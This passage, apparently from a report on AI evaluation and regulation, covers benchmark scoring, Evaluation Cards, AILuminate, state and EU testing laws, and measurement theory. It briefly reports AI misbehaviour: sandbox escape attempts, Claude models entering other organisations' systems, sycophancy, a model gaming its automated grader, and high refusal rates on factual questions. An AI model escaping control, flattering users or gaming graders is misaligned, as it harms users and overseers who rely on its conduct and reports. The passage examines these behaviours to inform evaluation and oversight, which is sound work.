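Outside testers can also run only what the developer lets them run. In June, Claude Fable 5 passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when its safeguards intervened. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, this happened on roughly 8 per cent of the tasks in the Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers as Fable's, while Vals AI published scores both with and without them. The benchmark Agents' Last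 Exam left nine such tasks out of its results for Fable 5.2, according to OpenAI's announcement of its competing model.

How testers count refusals can change a ranking. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. The new model answers 92 and solves 60 of them, and refuses the other 8, which go to an older model that solves 4. The score is 64 per cent if testers include the older model's answers, 60 per cent if they count every handover as a failure, and 65 per cent if they leave out the 8 tasks. Any of these could be the right number for some purpose, so testers who use the same tasks still need to agree on how to count refusals. None of them could test Mythos 5, because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

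### A common reporting format

The most thorough count of who reports what is *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which covers far more than flagship models. It includes about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, or roughly 17 per model. For 98.2 per cent of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where more than one organisation had reported the same measure, the figures differed by more than a 5 per cent threshold in 51.9 per cent of cases.

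The 98.2 per cent figure probably exaggerates the problem for the best-known models. Most of the 5,816 models are presumably minor ones that nobody else had reason to test, and the collection is not a complete record of published results because it relies on 30 contributing organisations. The disagreement rate is more relevant to leading models, since those are the ones several organisations test. When a second organisation tests a model, its result contradicts the first about half the time.

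The count depends on Every Eval Ever, a shared format that volunteers fill with results from many sources. Its fields record what a reader needs to interpret a score, such as who ran the test, how their organisation relates to the developer, the prompt template, the maximum answer length, and the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Converters translate the output of several common testing programs into this format, so evaluators don't have to fill in forms by hand.

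Evaluation Cards builds on it by combining the results with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. One source may call a model "gpt-4", another "gpt-4-0613" and a third "OpenAI GPT-4", which a computer would treat as three different models. The system first matches such names, then gives each score a detailed identifier. Its designers give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The identifier shows that the figure comes from Artificial Analysis and measures accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. Readers comparing it with another score can then see whether the two used different versions.

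Each card also flags missing settings, gaps in the documentation, differences between setups, and whether the developer or an outsider ran the test. The cards flagged missing settings in 96.5 per cent of results. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported on the same thing, the developers had supplied none of the settings the system checks for, and the outsiders about a sixth.

Reuel and colleagues standardized only the report format, so every evaluator can keep its own tasks, setup and scoring rule. They deliberately let evaluators leave fields blank, because earlier documentation schemes required extra work and few people adopted them. Developers do not have to take part, because the system gathers information that is already public. They do lose some control over the presentation, because a card shows a developer's score next to an outsider's lower one and marks the settings the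 developer left out.

The same choice also limits the format, because it cannot recover a temperature or prompts that a developer never publishes, and a partly empty card has no consequences for the company. A language model writes some of the benchmark descriptions. The system checks them for factual consistency, but a mistake in one could spread to every result for that benchmark. The format is like a metric label that outsiders can add on a manufacturer's behalf, provided that the manufacturer has disclosed the size of the bottle.

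### MLCommons

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of chipmakers, cloud companies and researchers, sets common tests for competing systems. Its best-known benchmark, MLPerf, began in 2018 and measures how quickly a computer system can train an AI model or run one that is already trained. In the stricter of its two divisions, every entrant uses the same model and must reach the same quality target. For training, the result is the number of minutes needed to reach that target.

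Companies run the MLPerf tests on their own machines and submit the results with their code, and other entrants can check a submission for mistakes before MLCommons publishes it. Nvidia and Google both take part, although they sell competing hardware. An entrant cannot pick its own workload to flatter its hardware, but it can choose which of the tests to enter. Buyers of expensive computers want to know which system is faster, and they can understand a result in minutes without knowing much about the test. MLPerf does not show whether OpenAI's model is better than Anthropic's, because it uses models only to test how fast the machines run.

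In December 2024 MLCommons released AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots. It has 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and hate speech. Developers can practise on half of the prompts, while MLCommons keeps the other half hidden so that nobody can train a model on them. Other AI models judge whether each reply breaks the benchmark's rules.

The grade depends on a comparison with a reference system made from open-weight models. If the reference gives unacceptable replies to 4 prompts in 100, a chatbot that does so for 2 to 6 is "Good", and one that does so for fewer is "Very Good". The top grade, "Excellent", requires fewer than one unacceptable reply in a thousand. No chatbot reached it in the first published results. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was "Very Good", while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro were "Good".

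Such broad grades hide differences, since one "Good" chatbot could fail nearly three times as often as another. They probably also make the test easier for companies to accept, because a small gap does not produce a public ranking. A developer that takes the official test gives up control of the questions and the grading but gets a result that customers can trust more than its own. However, the benchmark examines replies to single prompts, so a good grade is no evidence about whether the same model would try to get out of its sandbox while working for hours with software tools. That is the sort of behaviour that now worries developers and governments most.

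### Guidance from the government network

In its July 2026 guidance on automated evaluation, NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, standardized less than MLCommons did. In December 2025, CAISI hosted network members and people from industry in San Diego to look for practices they could agree on. The following February, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced a list of agreed practices and open questions, and acknowledged that the list reflected much of CAISI's own work. The July guidance was the network's first full guide to best practice.

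A developer that follows the guidance has to grade its own model and a rival's in the same way and keep better records. This would fill many of the gaps that Reuel and colleagues found, but the developer can still use whatever tests it likes.

The natural users of the guidance are the institutes themselves, which have run joint tests of the same models since the network began in November 2024. Common methods let Japan's institute, for example, check a result from Britain's. Companies do not have to follow the guidance and lose nothing by ignoring it. The network's membership also limits the guidance's reach. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, home to the leading developers of open-weight models, is not a member, and NIST said American participation was partly meant to counter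 "authoritarian influence". Chinese companies may still use the methods, which are public, but their government did not help write them.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both published their findings that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

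Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models in most respects, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. It also found that most models from both companies sometimes flattered users or went along with their false beliefs. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the developer's instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them, but weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some attempts to talk them out of their rules.

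On OpenAI's test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, so they seldom stated something false. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered far more of them and got more wrong. Each company could have defended a scoring rule that favoured its own models, because a wrong answer is worse than no answer in some jobs and a refusal is useless in others.

The companies had not agreed on common tests, so each used its own. Each also knew its own models better, and both warned against reading the results as an exact comparison. The models were already ageing when the reports came out, as OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier that month. Still, the exercise showed that rivals could test each other's models for safety and publish unflattering results about themselves. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude in August 2025 over an alleged breach of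 its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

The exchange does not seem to have become a regular practice. Two months later Anthropic released Petri, a tool that automatically probes models for bad behaviour, and reported results for 14 models from several developers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best, narrowly ahead of GPT-5. Anyone can run Petri, which is an advantage over a private exchange, but OpenAI had no corresponding role in that comparison. In November 2026 the safety results Gangwar reported for Mythos 5.2 again compared it with Anthropic's earlier models.

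### Why capability tests spread more easily

A company can profit from topping a coding benchmark, and it can omit the result if it does badly. Safety tests are less attractive. Suppose a company thinks it is equally likely to come first or last. In a coding test, it might gain customers worth 10 by coming first and lose 2 by coming last, for an average gain of 4. In a test of how often models deceive their users, it might gain only 2 by coming first, because most customers already assume the product is honest, and lose 10 by coming last, through bad publicity and lawsuits. The average is then a loss of 4, so the company would rather not take part. These numbers are invented, but they fit what the companies publish. The same reasoning explains why a developer would readily report that escape attempts fell from 21 to 3.1 per cent, since a comparison with its own previous model carries little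 risk of coming last.

Developers also have a better reason to hesitate, because they disagree about what a good result would be. A coding task has tests that pass or fail. Fable 5 hands some science questions to an older model, which lowered its usefulness in one benchmark after another, but a safety test might reward the same caution. A developer that accepts a rival's safety benchmark also accepts the rival's view of how cautious a model should be.

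Economists have long argued that firms with good results will disclose them, which exposes the rest. Suppose five developers would score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 on a trusted safety test. If buyers assume that any silent company is average, at 70, the two best will publish. The remaining three average 60, so the developer with 70 now has a reason to publish too, and after that the one with 60. Only the worst stays silent, and buyers can infer that it scored lowest.

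The argument requires a trusted test and buyers who notice which developers are missing from the results. AILuminate was an attempt to supply the test, at least for chatbots, and has offered developers a grade from an independent body since 2024. Neither of the November 2026 launches led with such a grade. Buyers do not seem to treat a gap in a table as a bad sign, and often they would be wrong to. A blank for Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, may only mean that Google had so far opened the model to a small group of users.

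## Laws that require AI developers to test and report

Developers publish few comparable safety results, and buyers do not seem to penalize them for this. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have required some testing and publication, but none of their laws specifies a test that every developer must run.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. The full duties apply to developers of such models whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Counting operations gives companies a clear rule, but it leaves out developers that get the same ability from less computing. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology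 must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The Legislature defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user.

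The developer decides which level of ability counts as dangerous and how to test for it. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card, so companies that already published thorough cards probably had little to change. The developer must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

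Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it threatens someone's life. Loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. Deception by a model counts only if the model was trying to get round its developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic's four disclosed cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems might therefore not have qualified.

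The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and a developer that breaks its own framework commits one.

New York's law began as a stricter bill. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the bill required annual safety reviews and allowed penalties of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's revenue threshold.

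The removal of a record-keeping requirement mattered more for shared evaluation than the change to the fines. An earlier New York State Senate text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* would have made developers record the specific tests they ran in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Developers' own files would then have contained much of the information that the Evaluation Cards project found missing from published results. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not include this requirement.

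The amended Act follows California's law closely, with a few differences. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, and it has 72 hours to report an incident once it has good reason to believe one has occurred. It must also file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements. California gave its regulator no comparable power. The New York office could perhaps ask developers to report their test setups in a common form without new legislation.

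### Illinois and its auditors

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law's definitions and thresholds are nearly the same as those of the other two states, but it adds an independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer has to publish a framework from January 2028 and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it meets the law's requirements on frameworks and reports.

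The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, but the developer may make the auditor read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking. In the audit report, the auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied, assess the developer's internal controls and describe the audit method. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. Failing to arrange an audit can cost the developer up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

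Illinois also requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, so that others can check their claims more easily. It does not specify the format, so two developers could use different ones, and someone would have to translate between them, as volunteers already do for capability benchmarks.

Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that late amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications and what the audit must cover, after Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others raised concerns. The amendments also moved the audit date from 2027 to 2028, which gives auditors more time to work out their methods.

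### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

The strictest of these duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be covered by this presumption in Europe but by none of the three state laws. The developer of a model with systemic risk has to evaluate it under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", try to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents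 without undue delay. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, several hundred times the largest single penalty in California.

The Act sets out what a developer must achieve and leaves most of the detail to a code of practice and harmonised standards. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Under the code, companies should run evaluations that are at least state-of-the-art on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The evaluations should be reproducible, and in most cases outside evaluators should take part. The code does not prescribe a benchmark. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google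 and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

Harmonised standards are engineering standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published the reference to a standard in the EU's official journal, regulators assume that a company following it meets the part of the law it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that uses its own method must prove that the method is good enough.

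Suppose that, under this arrangement, following the standard costs each of the ten firms that waited for one another 6, and proving that its own method is adequate costs 10. Each firm then saves 4 by using the standard, even if no competitor does. A voluntary standard can spread this way without one large buyer or an agreed date, provided that the underlying duty is compulsory and the standard exists.

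No shared standard for evaluating frontier models exists yet. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems, including standards on risk management, record-keeping and accuracy. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 they released the first draft, on quality management, for public comment, and they hoped to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

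The delay was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the high-risk duties, which were due to begin in August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, the amendment moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The standards bodies now have more time, and companies have less reason to adopt the drafts early. The amendment did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, and developers of those models still have only the code to rely on.

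### Evaluating, and evaluating in the same way

Legislators have so far been much more willing to require AI developers to test their models than to require them to use the same tasks, test setup, scoring rule or reporting format as their competitors.

| Law | Main duties begin | Who chooses the tests | Time to report an incident | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | The developer | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
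| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | The developer | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2028 for frameworks and audits | The developer | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | August 2025 | The developer, using "standardised" protocols | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

The state laws require testing only indirectly. A developer writes its own testing plan, publishes it, and can be fined for not following it. In its findings, the California Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but it standardised only the list of subjects that a framework must discuss.

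Suppose two developers want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. One sets its limit at expert-level answers on a written exam. The other sets it at the point where students using the model complete a laboratory procedure twice as often as students without it. The same model could exceed the first limit but not the second. Both frameworks could comply with all three states' laws, and a reader of both companies' reports could not tell which model was more dangerous.

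The European Act comes closer to the second duty because it requires "standardised" protocols. But no standards body has agreed on those protocols, so in practice the developer has a duty to evaluate well, and must choose a method and persuade the Commission that it reflects the state of the art. By contrast, under the American federal framework for testing hacking ability, the government may give every model the same classified test, but no developer has to submit a model for testing.

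Legislators had good reason not to name tests, since developers replaced several well-known benchmarks with new versions during 2026 and a legislature could not have amended a law each time. All three states do require a large developer to describe how its framework incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If NIST finishes its guidance on automated benchmarks, developers will have to explain publicly what they have done about it, though they could apparently answer that they have done very little.

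### Whether auditors need agreed methods

An auditor can do what Illinois asks without a common test, by checking a company's records to see whether it did what it promised. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which come from financial auditing and cover matters such as independence, evidence and record-keeping. These standards would help an auditor establish whether a developer ran a test, but they don't cover whether the test was any good.

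Financial auditors also have accounting rules that apply to every company, while the Illinois auditor mainly has the developer's own framework. If a company promises to test a model every week for attempts to evade control and misses a week, the auditor may have to report a deviation, while a company that promises only one test before release can pass after testing far less. A company that expects an audit therefore has a reason to promise less, although its framework would be public, so journalists and competitors could criticise it for being vague.

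Waiting for agreed methods would also delay learning which methods work. Nobody yet knows the best way to test for many of these risks, and a common method chosen too early could cause every auditor to miss the same problems. Auditors who use different methods may find different problems. Since Illinois requires them to publish their methods, later auditors could adopt the ones that worked.

Financial auditing offers some support for both positions. American accountants audited companies for decades before their profession wrote down detailed standards. In 1938 investigators found that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $10 million of stock in its warehouses. Its auditors had not checked the warehouses, because normal practice did not call for it, and the profession made such checks standard the following year. The auditors could work without an agreed method, but they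 missed fake stock that they would have had to look for under one.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) focuses mainly on who chooses the auditor. It argues that AI safety claims rest on tests by developers or firms they select, whereas independent bodies test cars and aircraft. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, assign them to audits and help pay for the audits with fees from developers that opt in.

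Under the Illinois law, an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. The clearinghouse would remove that reason by assigning auditors. The Federation preferred supervised private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions had, in its view, made federal agencies less independent. However, developers that expected poor results could decline to opt in unless Congress made the audits compulsory.

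Accreditation would also set common standards for auditors before it set them for tests. Two accredited firms could be equally competent and honest and still use different tasks. The clearinghouse would be well placed to align their methods, because it would see the work of many auditors and could make a common method a condition of accreditation. But it would have to decide which method was good enough, which government institutes, companies and researchers have not yet settled.

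### Federal attempts to override the states

In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order aimed at state AI laws. According to IAPP, it relies on Justice Department lawsuits and reduced federal broadband funding. The order thus puts a condition on federal money, as the metric highway programme did until Congress removed its deadline. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal move to override state AI laws since then, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase them. This is right about presidents acting alone, but an agency can sometimes override a state law, though only with authority from Congress.

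Congress could override the states directly. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, after seven weeks of comments, they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act.

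The bill would replace the state rules with stronger federal ones. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. Developers with revenue above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would need an annual compliance audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion that spent at least $10 billion would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organisation". Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

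The verifier would have a harder task than the Illinois auditor because it would have to decide whether a company's precautions were adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about that, since there is no agreed way to measure either. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. The developer would still hire its own verifier, but GAO would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

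In return, states could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office cites SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of such laws. States would keep their general laws, their protections for children and their rules on how people use AI.

The sponsors want uniform rules so that developers do not face a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). State laws on frontier safety differ little so far. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the three laws nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement, and notes that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". State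 laws could still diverge if New York uses its power to add reporting rules or if other states copy only some of the Illinois provisions.

The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but endorsed the narrower bill, according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would still displace state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. California and Illinois both protect employees who report dangers, so a federal law that replaced those protections could leave the public with less information.

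All three state legislatures had prepared for federal rules by letting a developer meet the incident-reporting duty through a federal standard that the state recognises as equivalent. Illinois will recognise a standard only if it also requires independent audits. A developer could then report once under one set of rules, without Congress having to override the state laws. By the end of November 2026 Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act, and the three state laws still stood.

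## How an AI evaluation differs from a unit of measure

An inch is exactly 25.4 millimetres, so an engineer can convert a drawing to millimetres for a factory abroad and convert it back without changing the part. AI evaluations have no such conversion factor, so a developer whose model scores 49 per cent on one coding benchmark cannot calculate its score on another from that figure. Even two results from the same benchmark may not be convertible if the test setups differ.

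### One benchmark, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and goal by trying things. Before launching it, the organisers tested about 500 members of the public, who could solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the benchmark compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with the median for the people who finished it.

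ARC Prize runs the games in two setups. The standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises a long history, as the developer's own products do. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in the adapted setup and 70.3 per cent in the standard one.

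| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Adapted score divided by standard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 1.42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 1.59 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 1.96 |

No single multiplier or fixed number of added points converts one column of scores into the other. ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort make a more complicated formula unlikely too, although the three models finish in the same order in both setups. In the standard setup, Astra scored 35.2 per cent with reasoning turned off and 17.5 per cent at the low setting. In the adapted setup, it scored 96.7 per cent with reasoning off and 98.0 per cent at the low setting. The second gap is small enough to be chance, but a formula would have to reverse the order of the two settings to convert one setup's scores into the other's.

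OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game afresh at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, up from 13.3 per cent, and produced about a sixth as much text.

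OpenAI recommended comparing models under the settings that customers actually use. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without company-specific settings keeps the comparison fair. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, would accept different settings if testers clearly reported them along with the cost. Both sides have a point, because a customer choosing a product wants to know what it can do as sold, while a researcher may want to know how much of the result comes from the model.

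ARC Prize now publishes scores for both a standard setup and an adapted one. These are separate results, unlike the quarts and litres on an American carton, which give the same volume in two units. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard setup at 81.2 per cent, but its score in an adapted setup can't be worked out from that figure.

### What measurement theory requires

Measurement theory is the study of when numbers can represent a property. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI evaluators rarely use it and outlined what a version for AI would need. The paper is a research proposal with no tests of its own, but its account of the older theory is a useful checklist.

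The theory starts with objects and a relation that people can observe, such as one rod being at least as long as another. Measuring the rods means finding a rule φ that gives each one a number, so that φ(*a*) ≥ φ(*b*) exactly when rod *a* is at least as long as rod *b*. Such a rule can exist only if any two rods can be compared, and if *a* is at least as long as *c* whenever *a* is at least as long as *b* and *b* is at least as long as *c*. The rule must also give two rods laid end to end the number φ(*a*) + φ(*b*). This requirement leaves only the unit to choose, which is why multiplying by the same number converts any length from inches to millimetres.

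Other properties have less structure, and the numbers then support fewer kinds of conversion and comparison. The AI examples below are Perrier's.

| Type of scale | Conversions that preserve its meaning | Familiar example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keeps the order | Places in a race | Ranking on a leaderboard |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number, then adding a constant | Celsius to Fahrenheit | A capability score from a statistical model of many tests |
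| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Inches to millimetres | Training time or energy use |

Capability in general may not even reach the first row. Suppose three models take three tests, with these invented scores:

| Model | Coding | Biology | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 20 | 80 |

B beats A on two of the three tests, C beats B on two, and A beats C on two. If "more capable" means better on most tests, these comparisons form a cycle, and no single number per model can represent them. Averaging removes the cycle and gives every model 50, but counting coding twice puts A first with 57.5, ahead of C with 50 and B with 42.5. The ranking then depends on the weights, which anyone who combines several benchmarks into an index has to choose.

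A single benchmark avoids this circularity because its scores are numbers, which have an order. The scores rank only performance on the benchmark's tasks in that setup. Drawing conclusions about an ability such as reasoning takes a further inference, which Perrier compares to psychologists inferring intelligence from answers to test questions.

Item response theory, a method from psychology, might help. It estimates how hard each question is and how able each candidate is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. If enough models took the same two benchmarks, evaluators could use it to place both on one interval scale, and a score on one would then predict a score on the other. The method assumes that one underlying ability, or a few, explains the results, so it would work badly for the three invented models, whose strengths have nothing in common. Perrier offers a capability score of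 this kind only as a hypothetical example.

The property being measured also has to stay the same from one measurement to the next. A steel rod's length doesn't change overnight, but a developer can retrain or adjust an AI product between tests. The problem is smaller for a fixed version of a model, though its behavior still varies with the reasoning setting, as GPT-6 Astra's did.

Rulers also have what metrologists call traceability. A manufacturer can check a ruler against a more accurate one, and that one against a national standard. AI evaluators have no comparable standard to check against when two of them disagree. They often cannot repeat each other's procedures, because the documentation of a typical benchmark covers little more than a tenth of the fields that Reuel and colleagues looked for.

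Some properties of AI are ratio quantities like length, such as energy, time and the number of arithmetic operations in training. This may be partly why the laws in California and Europe use operations to decide which models they cover. An official can check whether a total exceeds 10²⁶ before anyone agrees on what capability means, but the count measures only an input.

### Disagreement about what to measure

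Americans who argued about metric units agreed on what length was, but AI developers and their critics often disagree about what they are measuring. In September 2026 they disagreed publicly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the AGI era based on GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 per cent in the adapted setup.

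ARC Prize, which built the test, did not agree that the result showed this. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and pointed out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economic work. An EconoTimes article from October 2026 noted that the company had published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks, so the puzzle score did not settle whether the model met that definition. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but expected the model to struggle with open-ended problems. All of them accepted the scores but disagreed about what the scores measured.

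Safety is harder still to define. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6 per cent for alignment on a test called GDPx, up from a previous best of 9.3 per cent. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which the model asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quoted this result and still judged the model "pretty misaligned", because it tended to pursue what an automated grader would reward rather than what the user meant. A model can ask permission in an insurance task and game its grader in a coding task, so the score and Mowshowitz's judgement may both be right.

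The phrase "four times" also implies that alignment is a ratio quantity like length. If the score is the share of checks passed, Astra failed 62.4 per cent of them and Fable 5.2 failed 90.7 per cent, so Astra's failure rate was less than a third lower. Converting lengths to another unit would leave a fourfold difference unchanged.

Developers also choose the conditions for measuring each property. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because that reflects most use, and its capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. Each choice makes sense, but the safety results may not hold at the setting used for the capability tests.

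Disagreements like this can be resolved. Early thermometer makers found that mercury and alcohol thermometers marked at the same two fixed points gave different readings between those points, and scientists eventually settled on a definition of temperature that did not depend on the liquid. Measurement of AI capability might improve in the same way, although measurement of length never had to.

### Training towards a test

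A developer can change what a benchmark score means by training a model on the benchmark, whereas a manufacturer cannot change what a millimetre means by measuring a bolt. The developer may do this by accident, because published questions and answers end up in the text that models learn from.

ARC Prize has found signs of contamination, meaning leaks of test material into training. The puzzles in its earlier benchmarks are coloured grids, which models receive as digits. In 2025, ARC Prize noticed that model reasoning matched the digits to the right colours even though the prompt had not mentioned them, so the models had evidently learned the format in training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report, describes new forms of contamination. Knowing the colours does not give a model the answer to a puzzle it has never seen, but it may help, and nobody can say by how much.

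Training a model on thousands of invented puzzles is not necessarily cheating, because it may teach the model something general, just as practising algebra makes a student better at algebra. But nobody can tell from the score alone whether this has happened. At the end of 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified on ARC-AGI-2, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent. A year later, a model trained from scratch for the competition scored 35.69 per cent on its public leaderboard. That model had 76 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while a large language model has hundreds of billions. The two results come from different question sets, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, a very small specialised model came close to the score of one that could also write software and summarise contracts, so similar scores were evidence of very different abilities.

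### How tests wear out

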